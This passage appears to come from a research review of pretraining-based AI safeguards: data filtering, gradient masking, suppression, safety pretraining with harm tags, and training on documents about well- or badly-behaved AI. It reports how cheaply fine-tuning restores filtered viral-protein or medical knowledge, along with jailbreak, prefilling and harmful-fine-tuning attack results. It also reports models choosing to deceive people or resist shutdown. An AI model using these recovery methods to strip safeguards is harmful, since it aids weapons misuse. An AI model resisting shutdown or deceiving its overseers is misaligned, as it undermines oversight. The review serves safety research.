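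### Masking can contain some of the missed text

Roland and colleagues' GRAM method, which directs each sensitive subject into a removable module, held up much better than filtering when half of the labels were missing. Its compute ratio on the forgotten subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues suspect that once labelled examples have made a module specialise in a subject, similar unlabelled text mostly changes that module too. Deleting the module then removes much of what the model learned from the missed text.

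Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in more detail with a related method, selective gradient masking. They reserve a small group of parameters for the forget domain. Text labelled as hazardous updates only these parameters. When the model trains on text that a classifier labels harmless with high confidence, they switch the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label updates all the parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

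In their main test the model learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, and they tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and calculated a measure called leakage:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but only reached the loss on Spanish that an ordinarily trained model would reach with 965,000. The ratio of the second number to the first, called leakage, was 0.0067, so the missed text improved the model's Spanish only as much as less than 1% of that amount would in ordinary training.

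The largest model in this test had 64 million parameters, and its leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. If a frontier model had a leakage of 0.02, the 360 million missed tokens in a 36-trillion-token run would have the effect of about 7 million, slightly more than the 5.5 million listed in the table for a 550-billion-token run.

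The low leakage figures, and their improvement with scale, apply only to masking. Ordinary filtering leaves any page it misses in the training data, so its leakage is always 1. In the Spanish test, the benefit of filtering fell quickly once even a few stories got through.

The results on Spanish and English text may also overstate how well masking works. The two languages use largely different words, which makes it easy for a network to keep them apart, whereas dangerous biology shares its vocabulary with ordinary biology. The GRAM experiment used real scientific text and code in a larger model, where missing labels restored about a fifth of what the method had removed. That is much better than the 70% for filtering, but far from negligible. Masking also deliberately trains the model on the hazardous text, so the developer has a model with that knowledge until it deletes the reserved parameters.

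Shilov and colleagues also tried their method on Wikipedia, where the labeling mistakes came from a real topic classifier instead of being added deliberately. They trained a 254-million-parameter model and used masking to remove its knowledge of biology. At the same performance on other subjects, masking removed more biology than either of two filters, probably because articles on medicine or the environment contain biology that an article-level label misses. Masking slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6%. That would be a substantial slowdown in a frontier run, but arguably a reasonable one if the alternative is a filter with a recall of 99.985%.

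### Working out what no single page states

Better labels don't help if a model can infer the missing knowledge from text that everyone agrees is harmless. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between well-known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". When they asked for the city's name, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so it must have worked out the location during training.

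Models showed similar abilities in other tasks. Those trained only on the inputs and outputs of a simple function could often write down its definition, and those trained on the results of coin flips could tell to some degree how biased a coin was. The ability was unreliable. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models did better than chance but still poorly.

Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, but OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned the two models differently, so the comparison doesn't show how fast. The researchers thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could apply the ability to anything as complex as hazardous knowledge. Current frontier models are far more capable, so that judgement is little evidence of what they can do.

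Image models provide a possible parallel. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data from which a classifier had removed every picture it considered unsafe, and the models still produced some unsafe pictures. The paper argues that the models combined elements of individually safe pictures. A recheck of the 7.85 million training images supports this, since a majority vote found only 1.0% of them unsafe. However, that is still about 78,000 images, and if a modest number of examples is enough to teach a model to produce unsafe pictures, the missed images could explain more of the result than the paper suggests. The parallel is also imperfect, because combining familiar elements into a new picture is a different task from deriving a scientific fact.

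Roland and colleagues' filtered models kept getting better at predicting text on subjects they had never trained on, so they must have learned from text on related subjects. But predicting a nuclear physics paper fairly well is very different from knowing how to build something.

How much practical weapons knowledge a model could rebuild in this way depends on whether harmless text contains enough information to determine it. Five thousand directly relevant distances leave only one possible location for City 50337. Textbook chemistry and biology similarly determine general principles, so a strong model could probably recover those even if a filter removed every page that applied them to weapons. But people learn much practical knowledge by testing which of several plausible methods fails, and ordinary textbooks may not contain the results. A better model can narrow down the possibilities,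 but it can't infer a result that the remaining text doesn't determine.

Many practical details are not specific to weapons, which weakens that limit. Treutlein and colleagues mention that implicit evidence could remain in standard laboratory protocols, and a filter designed to keep legitimate biology would leave those in. A model could combine the protocols with principles it has inferred, and would do this better if it could reason at length, which the experiments on City 50337 did not allow. The details a model is least likely to recover are those that only people who had worked on a weapon would have discovered and written down. A filter most needs to catch the pages containing these details, and a blocklist of technical terms has a good chance of finding them because they are few and specialised.

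## What it costs to restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, and how the cost scales

The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore filtered knowledge matters most for open-weight models, because a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse suspicious fine-tuning jobs. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured this amount at several model sizes. In one, fine-tuning with less than $80 of computing restored what a filter had kept out of the largest model. In the other, an extra step during pretraining made recovery take twenty times as much text, but recovery without that step took very little.

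### A large drop can be quick to reverse

A filtered model's score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the filtered knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 1.03 billion parameters on text without most of its medical documents. They also treated one model with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject. Filtering alone raised the loss on medical papers by 0.21 compared with an unfiltered model, and adding RMU raised it by 4.05. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered one. The RMU model needed 0.15 million, only about 50% more, although its loss had risen almost twenty times as much.

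Rosati and colleagues explain why this can happen. A model's predictions depend on its weights, but its speed of learning depends on how those predictions change when the weights change, so two models can make identical predictions and still learn at different speeds. In a simple network, for example, doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next can leave every prediction the same but change the effect of an identical fine-tuning step. So even a proof that a model contains nothing from the removed documents would not show that it is slow to learn them. A model may also resist an attack only because of how its weights happen to be scaled, and Rosati and colleagues argue that safeguards built in during pretraining may add little or no resistance once one accounts for this scaling.

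### Protein models: a growing effect and an $80 repair

A protein language model treats a protein as a string of letters, one per amino acid, and learns by filling in hidden letters. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting which mutations will damage a protein. The models are usually open-weight. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, removed viral data before training as a safeguard.

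For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere trained models of the ESM-2 design at five sizes, each on about 315 billion tokens. They used four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones removed. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database). The second removed proteins from all viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells (0.26%), and the third removed all viral proteins (0.88%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8% in total).

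The effect on viral proteins grew with each increase in model size, while the filtered models' loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models'. The researchers also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models' predictions for viral proteins by only 36% as much as the unfiltered models'. For other proteins, the figure was 99%.

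Most of this effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. They accounted for about 78% of the added loss at 3 billion parameters when the filter removed all viral proteins. Influenza A accounted for 0.3% at 650 million parameters. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and filtering can only remove an ability that the model would otherwise have had. The growth with size may therefore be weak evidence about viruses that these models handle badly at any size.

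To measure recovery, the researchers continued training the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins that the filter had removed, and checked at intervals whether each had caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size. The table covers the widest filter, and its recovery figures are for unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, together one of the slowest groups to recover. The token counts are calculated from the number of training steps.

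| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | at most 0.13 billion | at most 0.04% | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | at most 0.13 billion | at most 0.04% | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | $14–15 |
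| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

These cost estimates are based on a price of $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at about a third of its maximum speed. On the same assumptions, pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $19,000, so an attacker could undo the filter for less than half a percent of that. Restoring the predictions about mutations cost less, about $16 to $23.

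Models need even less fine-tuning than these figures suggest to relearn some of the viruses that people worry about most. At 650 million parameters, the models caught up on influenza A and most human-infecting viruses by the first check, although filtering had reduced performance most on the human-infecting group. Retroviruses dominate that group but make up only 12,703 of the removed sequences, which suggests that a model can relearn them from relatively few examples.

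The recovery also seems genuine. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored 3-billion-parameter model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on viral proteins it had not been trained on (the score is a correlation, with a maximum of 1). The filtered model remained 0.063 behind. Training on measurements from non-viral proteins alone still shrank the filtered model's deficit from 0.116 to 0.091, so harmless data restored about a fifth of the missing ability. This fits *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a simple readout of a model's internal activity can reveal useful signals without retraining the model.

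ESM-2 models are worse at viral proteins than some other model designs, so the results may not carry over to those designs. The researchers tried only ordinary fine-tuning, and an attack that needs fewer resources may exist. None of their scores measures how much a model would help someone make a dangerous virus.

### Training against the removed text

In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi train the model against some of the documents that a filter would normally discard. They rank web documents by medical content and remove the top ones, up to 20% of all tokens. This catches 99% of the medical documents in their test set, although more than half of what it removes is not medical. They then pretrain on the remaining text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they take one step that makes the true next token less likely in the most medical of the removed documents. The ordinary steps repair most of the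 damage this does to other subjects. The method needs about 2% more computation and a third to a half more memory.

They trained models at four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, then counted how many tokens of fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's PubMed loss.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER relative to filtering alone |
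|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 3.1× |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million | 4.1× |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 13.5× |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The advantage over filtering alone grew with each increase in model size, and the side effects were modest. At the largest size, the loss on general text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. The loss on correct answers to biology exam questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting at that size, so the last increase isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. They pretrained each model once and repeated the fine-tuning three times.

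Suppression has to happen during pretraining to have this effect. When the same reversed steps were applied to a finished 521-million-parameter model, recovery took only 1.06 times as long as with filtering alone. The effect also depends on how the training algorithm handles its running averages of past updates. One version of DETER shared these averages between the ordinary and the reversed steps. In a 224-million-parameter model, sharing them made the initial medical loss about three times as high relative to the unfiltered model, but the model recovered sooner than the version with separate averages.

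The filtered models matched the unfiltered models' PubMed loss after about three fine-tuning steps of about 41,000 tokens each. That is hardly enough text to learn medicine, and other measurements suggest that they didn't. When the filtered 521-million-parameter model reached the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, its loss on correct answers to medical questions was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than before fine-tuning. It had probably learned how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model's PubMed loss was easy to match because that model had trained on educational web pages, with no special training on medical papers.

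Glarou and Jaggi also ran a longer attack, which gives a better idea of what happens to the knowledge itself. They fine-tuned the two largest model sizes for a number of tokens equal to 0.08% of pretraining, or about 16 million tokens for the larger. At the end, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the models with document filtering alone. But they were about level with the models trained with token filtering, so the large advantage over token filtering in the table did not last on medical questions.

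It is also unclear how much of DETER's resistance is open to Rosati and colleagues' objection. Glarou and Jaggi made the comparison fairer by choosing the most effective learning rate and schedule against each model, but they did not test whether the reversed steps had merely left the weights in a form that is slow to fine-tune.

### When suppression should start

Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting the reversed steps after 20% or 60% of pretraining, keeping the number of reversed steps fixed and the general loss about equal. Starting at 60% made recovery slowest at every model size. At 113 million parameters, recovery took 3.7 times as long as with filtering alone when the reversed steps started at 60%, and 3.1 times as long when they started at the beginning of pretraining. The corresponding figures were 6.8 and 4.1 at 224 million parameters, and 16.0 and 13.5 at 521 million.

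A later start fits the same number of reversed steps into a shorter period, so they are closer together. This spacing does not explain the difference, because at 113 million parameters, using the same short interval from the beginning gave only 2.8 times the resistance.

For larger models, an early start seems better overall. At 521 million parameters, it kept about 85% of the latest start's resistance and damaged biology less, with the loss on exam answers rising by 0.70 instead of 1.02. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, so a reversed step damages both, and that larger models may separate them sooner.

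This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works much better when it begins at the start of training. All the models in this comparison trained on filtered text throughout, and only the reversed steps began late. A developer who discovers a problem halfway through a run could still add suppression, but it would have to counteract knowledge the model had already learned from unfiltered text.

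### Why the share of pretraining grows in one study and shrinks in another

The protein researchers report that larger models need a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover filtered knowledge, while Rathi and Radford found that the share shrinks as their filtered models get larger. Most of this disagreement comes from the two teams using different denominators to calculate the share.

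Let R be the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery and D the number of pretraining tokens. The share is R / D. Suppose that R grows as a power of the number of parameters N:

R ∝ N^r

The protein models all had the same D, so their share grows as N^r. Rathi and Radford trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so D grows in proportion to N and the share changes as N^(r − 1). If r is between 0 and 1, the share rises with N when D is fixed and falls when D grows in proportion to N. With r at 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times as many tokens to recover. The share is then 10 times as large if D is fixed, but a tenth as large if D has grown 100-fold.

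The DETER experiments used the compute-optimal design. With filtering alone, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to restore the filtered knowledge, as a share of pretraining tokens, fell roughly twelvefold, from about 0.006% in the smallest model to 0.0005% in the largest. Most of that drop came from a ninefold increase in the pretraining budget, since the number of fine-tuning tokens fell only from 0.13 million to 0.10 million.

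As model size increased, the number of tokens needed for recovery rose in the protein models but fell slightly in the filtered medical models. A larger model learns more from each fine-tuning step, which shortens recovery, but it may also have more to regain. The protein researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Those models did improve faster per step, but their deficit had grown even more. In the medical models, the deficit on PubMed was about the same at the two largest sizes (0.23 and 0.21), so faster learning could shorten recovery.

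The protein trend is also less certain at the largest model sizes than the compute figures suggest. The compute needed to restore the filtered knowledge rose at least threefold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, but the larger model uses about four times as much compute per token. The ranges for the number of tokens overlap, so the larger model may have needed no more data than the smaller one.

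DETER's recovery took about 0.017%, 0.010%, 0.015% and 0.010% of pretraining tokens at the four sizes, with no clear trend. The number of tokens needed to undo suppression therefore grew roughly in proportion to the pretraining budget, while the number needed to undo filtering alone grew more slowly.

### Recovery in tokens, computation and money

The next table compares the largest models. Every row except the second uses the protein researchers' figures for the fine-tuning needed to restore filtered knowledge. The second row shows the 305-million-token attack by O'Brien and colleagues, which left their filtered models below the unfiltered one, so full recovery would take more fine-tuning than that row shows.

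| Model and safeguard | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Operations | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 3 billion, filtering | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.4–2.4 × 10¹⁹ | $47–79 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion, filtering | more than 305 million | more than 0.06% | more than 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | more than about $50 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 6 × 10¹⁴ | under 1 cent |
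| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, DETER | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | about 4 cents |

The two filtered text models differ more than 3,000-fold in the number of tokens needed to restore the filtered knowledge. Model size can hardly explain this, since the number barely changed over a ninefold range of sizes. The choice of test probably matters much more. Glarou and Jaggi stopped fine-tuning when a model could predict medical papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions about specific facts. A few steps of fine-tuning are enough to learn the style of a paper, but not thousands of facts. If so, the measurements based on PubMed loss, including the 4-cent figure, seriously understate the cost of restoring useful knowledge.

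### What the trends would mean at trillions of tokens

Extrapolating these results to a model like Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, gives very different costs depending on whether the number of tokens needed for recovery or their share of pretraining stays constant. If recovery kept taking roughly 0.1 million tokens, as it did after filtering in the DETER experiments, it would cost less than a dollar. If it took the same share of pretraining as in DETER, 0.010%, it would need about 1.6 billion tokens and cost $13,000. If it took the same share as for the largest protein model, it would need 39 to 65 billion tokens and cost roughly $310,000 to $530,000.

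Pretraining would cost about $125 million at the same prices, so even the last figure is less than half a percent of that. It might stop an individual, but not a government or a well-funded company. An attacker also may not need to match the unfiltered model, because a partly restored large model could already be dangerous.

Neither study tested whether the number of tokens needed for recovery depends on a model's parameter count or on the length of its pretraining, and this greatly changes the estimate for a small model trained on a lot of text, such as Qwen3-8B. If it depends on parameter count and not on pretraining length, Qwen3-8B would need about as many tokens as the largest protein model, at a cost of $120 to $210. If recovery instead takes the same share of pretraining, it would need 90 to 150 billion tokens, at a cost of $14,000 to $24,000. To tell which estimate is closer, researchers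 would have to fine-tune filtered models of the same size that were pretrained on different amounts of text.

In the protein models with 650 million parameters, the deficit from the widest filter grew from 0.058 to 0.147 when pretraining was six times longer. If the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge grew in proportion to that deficit, it would increase with the token budget, but more slowly than the budget itself. On web text, however, a longer run might include more pages that the filter missed, which would leave an attacker with less to restore.

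### Why data may be a larger obstacle than computing

All the costs above exclude the price of the data. This makes little difference for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Hazardous text is harder to assemble. Creating the WMDP benchmark and its datasets cost about 4,000 times as much as the compute for one attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

The amount of hazardous text needed for recovery could also grow faster than the amount available. If 0.1% of Llama 3.1 405B's training text were hazardous, it would contain about 16 billion hazardous tokens. Recovery would take 39 to 65 billion if it required the same share of the training tokens as it did for the protein models. An attacker would then have to repeat the available text several times, which teaches a model less than new text would.

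When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the results of O'Brien and colleagues, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The protein results suggest that whether a filtered model can acquire such capabilities depends on the data used in further training. The protein models recovered completely when trained on the removed data, but mostly stayed bad at any virus family missing from the further training. At 650 million parameters, filtering out some families mainly reduced performance on those families, so the models had learned little about one family from the others. The researchers find this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to dangerous biological data.

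Scarce text can still be public, however. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents from public corpora, so the difficulty for an attacker is finding and sorting the right ones. Fine-tuning also takes skill that some attackers lack, but it is becoming easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data is public.

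Attackers can also reuse the same data for each new model, but they have to pay for the computing every time. If a well-sorted collection of hazardous text leaked, anyone could use it to fine-tune any open-weight model released afterwards, and would pay only for the computing.

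## What safety-oriented training text did in small runs

An attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge has to supply text on the missing subject. Unsafe behaviour is usually easier to restore, because the model never lost the ability to produce it. From ordinary web text, a model learns to follow a question with an answer, a refusal, an insult or a joke. Safety-oriented pretraining makes the safe responses more likely, but later training can reverse this.

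A toy formula shows how this competition can mislead a test. Let r be the strength of a model's tendency to refuse a dangerous request and c the strength of its tendency to comply:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − c))

Suppose r − c, the log-odds of refusing rather than complying, is 5 in one model and 8 in another. Both refuse more than 99% of the time, so we could hardly distinguish them with an ordinary test. If later training on something unrelated strengthens compliance by 5, the first model refuses 50% of the time and the second 95%. Safety text has to outweigh whatever the model learns afterwards, whereas a filter's effect depends mainly on what the model can learn from the remaining text. The effect of safety text could therefore weaken with scale while the effect of filtering grows.

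### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 into formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, producing about 100 billion tokens. One original was an archive page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was.

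Pages that scored 4 or 5 became the refusal dialogues. The researchers also had a Llama model turn these into articles about the ethics involved, which they call moral education.

They also inserted a special marker, called a harm tag, at random positions in text that the classifiers had flagged, amounting to 5% of the text's length. The marker never appears in harmless text, so the model learns to predict it where the content is harmful. SafeBeam uses this during decoding, when the model's probabilities are turned into text. It keeps several candidate continuations, checks how probable the marker is as the next token in each, and drops the half where it is most probable.

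The models had 1.7 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues measured attack success at three stages:

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction tuning that included safety examples | near zero | near zero |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | 38.8% | 8.4% |

Anyone who tested only after instruction tuning would have concluded that the pretraining text made no difference. The mathematics problems contained nothing harmful, yet they undid most of the safety training in the ordinary model. (The paper also says that this model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would put it at about 10% before the mathematics, not near zero.)

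To find out which text mattered, the researchers added the ingredients one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their figures show a gain of 5.1 points from moral education and 8.5 from the refusal dialogues. They added each ingredient to the earlier ones, so the figures don't show what any of them would do alone.

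The text by itself accounts for 18.8 points of the drop from 38.8% to 8.4%, and the harm tags for the other 11.6. The tags had to be there during pretraining, because when the researchers introduced them only in instruction tuning, attack success after the mathematics was about 30%. Unlike the text, the tags also depend on the decoding method. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are much less effective without SafeBeam, which anyone who runs the model on their own computer can replace.

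*Beyond Safe Data* also tested the released model against stronger attacks. The model refused nearly all direct requests, but after fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its attack success rate rose above 75%, as did that of a model with ordinary pretraining. SafeBeam only brought it down to above 60%. Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, and their ordinary model wasn't a matched control, but the result suggests that safety pretraining protects much better against accidental erosion than against deliberate attack.

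### The same text, introduced earlier or later

Sam and four colleagues, who had all worked on *Safety Pretraining*, tested when the interventions should begin. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. For three of them, they introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training, and used only harmless text before then. They trained the fourth on only harmless text throughout.

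Each model was tested with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, which draws each token at random from the ten most probable. The last row of the table covers an attack that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model comply.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
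| After mathematics fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

An earlier start also meant more safety text. That can't explain the ordinary sampling column, where the model that had seen the most safety text was not the safest. It could explain the first three rows of the SafeBeam column, because the model that started at 0% was trained the most on predicting the marker.

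The models' internal activations fit the SafeBeam results. A linear classifier applied to the final layer separated harmful from harmless web text more cleanly in models that had started the safety interventions earlier, especially when the training text included tags.

Starting early didn't reduce the models' general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% for models that started at 0% and 36.1% for those trained only on harmless text. The gap was wider on a trivia test, at 12.7% against 6.0%, probably because the rewritten pages preserved facts that the model trained only on harmless pages never saw. With ordinary sampling, the models that started early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

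### When harmful text makes a model safer

The base model that Sam and colleagues trained only on harmless text was the least safe of the four with ordinary sampling. Maini and colleagues had found the same pattern after mathematics fine-tuning, where keeping only the harmless pages raised attack success by 5 points. Their explanation is that a model which has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues' filter succeeded at a different job, which was to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A model can lack knowledge of a virus and still not recognise that a question about it is dangerous, and it has to recognise the danger to refuse the question.

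Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea by adding toxic text to the training data. (This is a different Li from the one behind *Beyond Safe Data*.) They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

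One of these was steering, which means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from ordinary text, then pushing the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
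| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it. It was less toxic after every treatment, but only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. The benefit of steering was largest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank at higher proportions.

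Li and colleagues explain this through what they call entanglement. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for them overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for feature i, with length 1, its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j other than i

An entanglement value of 0 means that a developer can change the feature without changing any other, and a value near 1 means that some other feature will change almost as much. In a tiny network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text will have no separate direction for toxicity, and steering the model away from it will damage something else.

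The loss figures support this. Weak steering left the 4chan model with a loss of 2.65 and a toxicity of 16.3. Medium steering of the clean model did more damage, with a loss of 2.72, and still left toxicity at 28.3. (Strong steering is a poor bargain in either model. It raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23.)

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, optimised attack strings succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, but with 200 prompts that gap could easily be chance. Without steering, both rates were at least 80%. A developer who releases the weights of such a model can't make users apply the steering, so some would have a more toxic model.

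*Beyond Safe Data* gives another reason why removing harmful text may not be enough: a model can derive the harmful behaviour from harmless text. Li and colleagues invented a small world of drugs and their effects. Text that starts from a drug and reports a bad effect counts as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects. Text that starts from a bad effect and names a drug to produce it counts as harmful. They trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, then taught them to refuse harmful requests.

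A model that had never seen the harmful direction could still infer it. When an attacker wrote the opening of its answer, the model gave the harmful information up to 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43.2% of the time. Rewriting the harmful examples as warnings gave higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a bad effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

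Their own remedy inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and teaches the model to stop after writing "unsafe". In the invented world, this cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with accuracy at 75%. They also trained models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. At every size, attacks succeeded less often on models trained with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training than on models trained with verdicts only in post-training. But the post-training-only models quickly got better at telling safe from unsafe text as size increased, so the advantage in that skill from also using verdicts in pretraining may shrink in larger models.

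The protection also depends on a company controlling the model. In the main fine-tuning tests, the company is assumed to mix a few safety examples into a customer's data and start each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Without those two measures, attack success at 1.7 billion parameters rose from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

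Tice and colleagues instead tested how a model acts when it is told that it is an AI and has something to gain from deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Web text contains many examples of AI systems doing this, in novels and in safety research, and the researchers suspected that a model told it is an AI would draw on them.

Researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Two models also got extra documents about AIs that behaved either well or badly, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. For another model, the researchers instead removed text about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining documents. To study timing, they trained more models with only 500 million tokens of the added documents, either spread through midtraining or included in an extra billion tokens of training at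 the end.

The shared post-training included about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action from a pair when the prompt identified the model as an AI.

| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 12% |
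| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6% | 20% |
| Well-behaved AI, final billion tokens | 1% | 14% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI, midtraining only | 67% | 47% |
| Badly behaved AI, final billion tokens | 74% | 48% |

The unmodified base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Random choice between the two options would give 50%, so the model had a weak preference for good behaviour and no real inclination to misbehave. Training on documents about well-behaved AI made this preference strong. Post-training narrowed the gap between the two models from 36 percentage points to 29. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the misaligned option was chosen 34% of the time by the unmodified model and 9% by the model trained on those documents.

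The researchers wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 test scenarios, so the models might just have learned those scenarios. To check, they held back 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The base model's rate fell on these too, from 40% to 6%. Including the documents about badly behaved AI throughout training had no effect on the held-back questions.

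The effect did not generalize very far, however. Tice and colleagues also tried about 880 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but these had much less effect than the targeted documents. They suggest that most of the novels' text was about other things, or that the targeted documents worked because they resembled the test. The added documents barely changed the models' answers on a standard personality questionnaire and did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

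Two released models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, also scored low without any of these documents, picking the misaligned action 13% and 14% of the time. They differ from the experimental models in too many ways to say why. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 2 to 4 points lower with the added text, though some of that difference may be chance because each variant was trained only once, at about $35,000 per run.

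### Where the results agree and conflict

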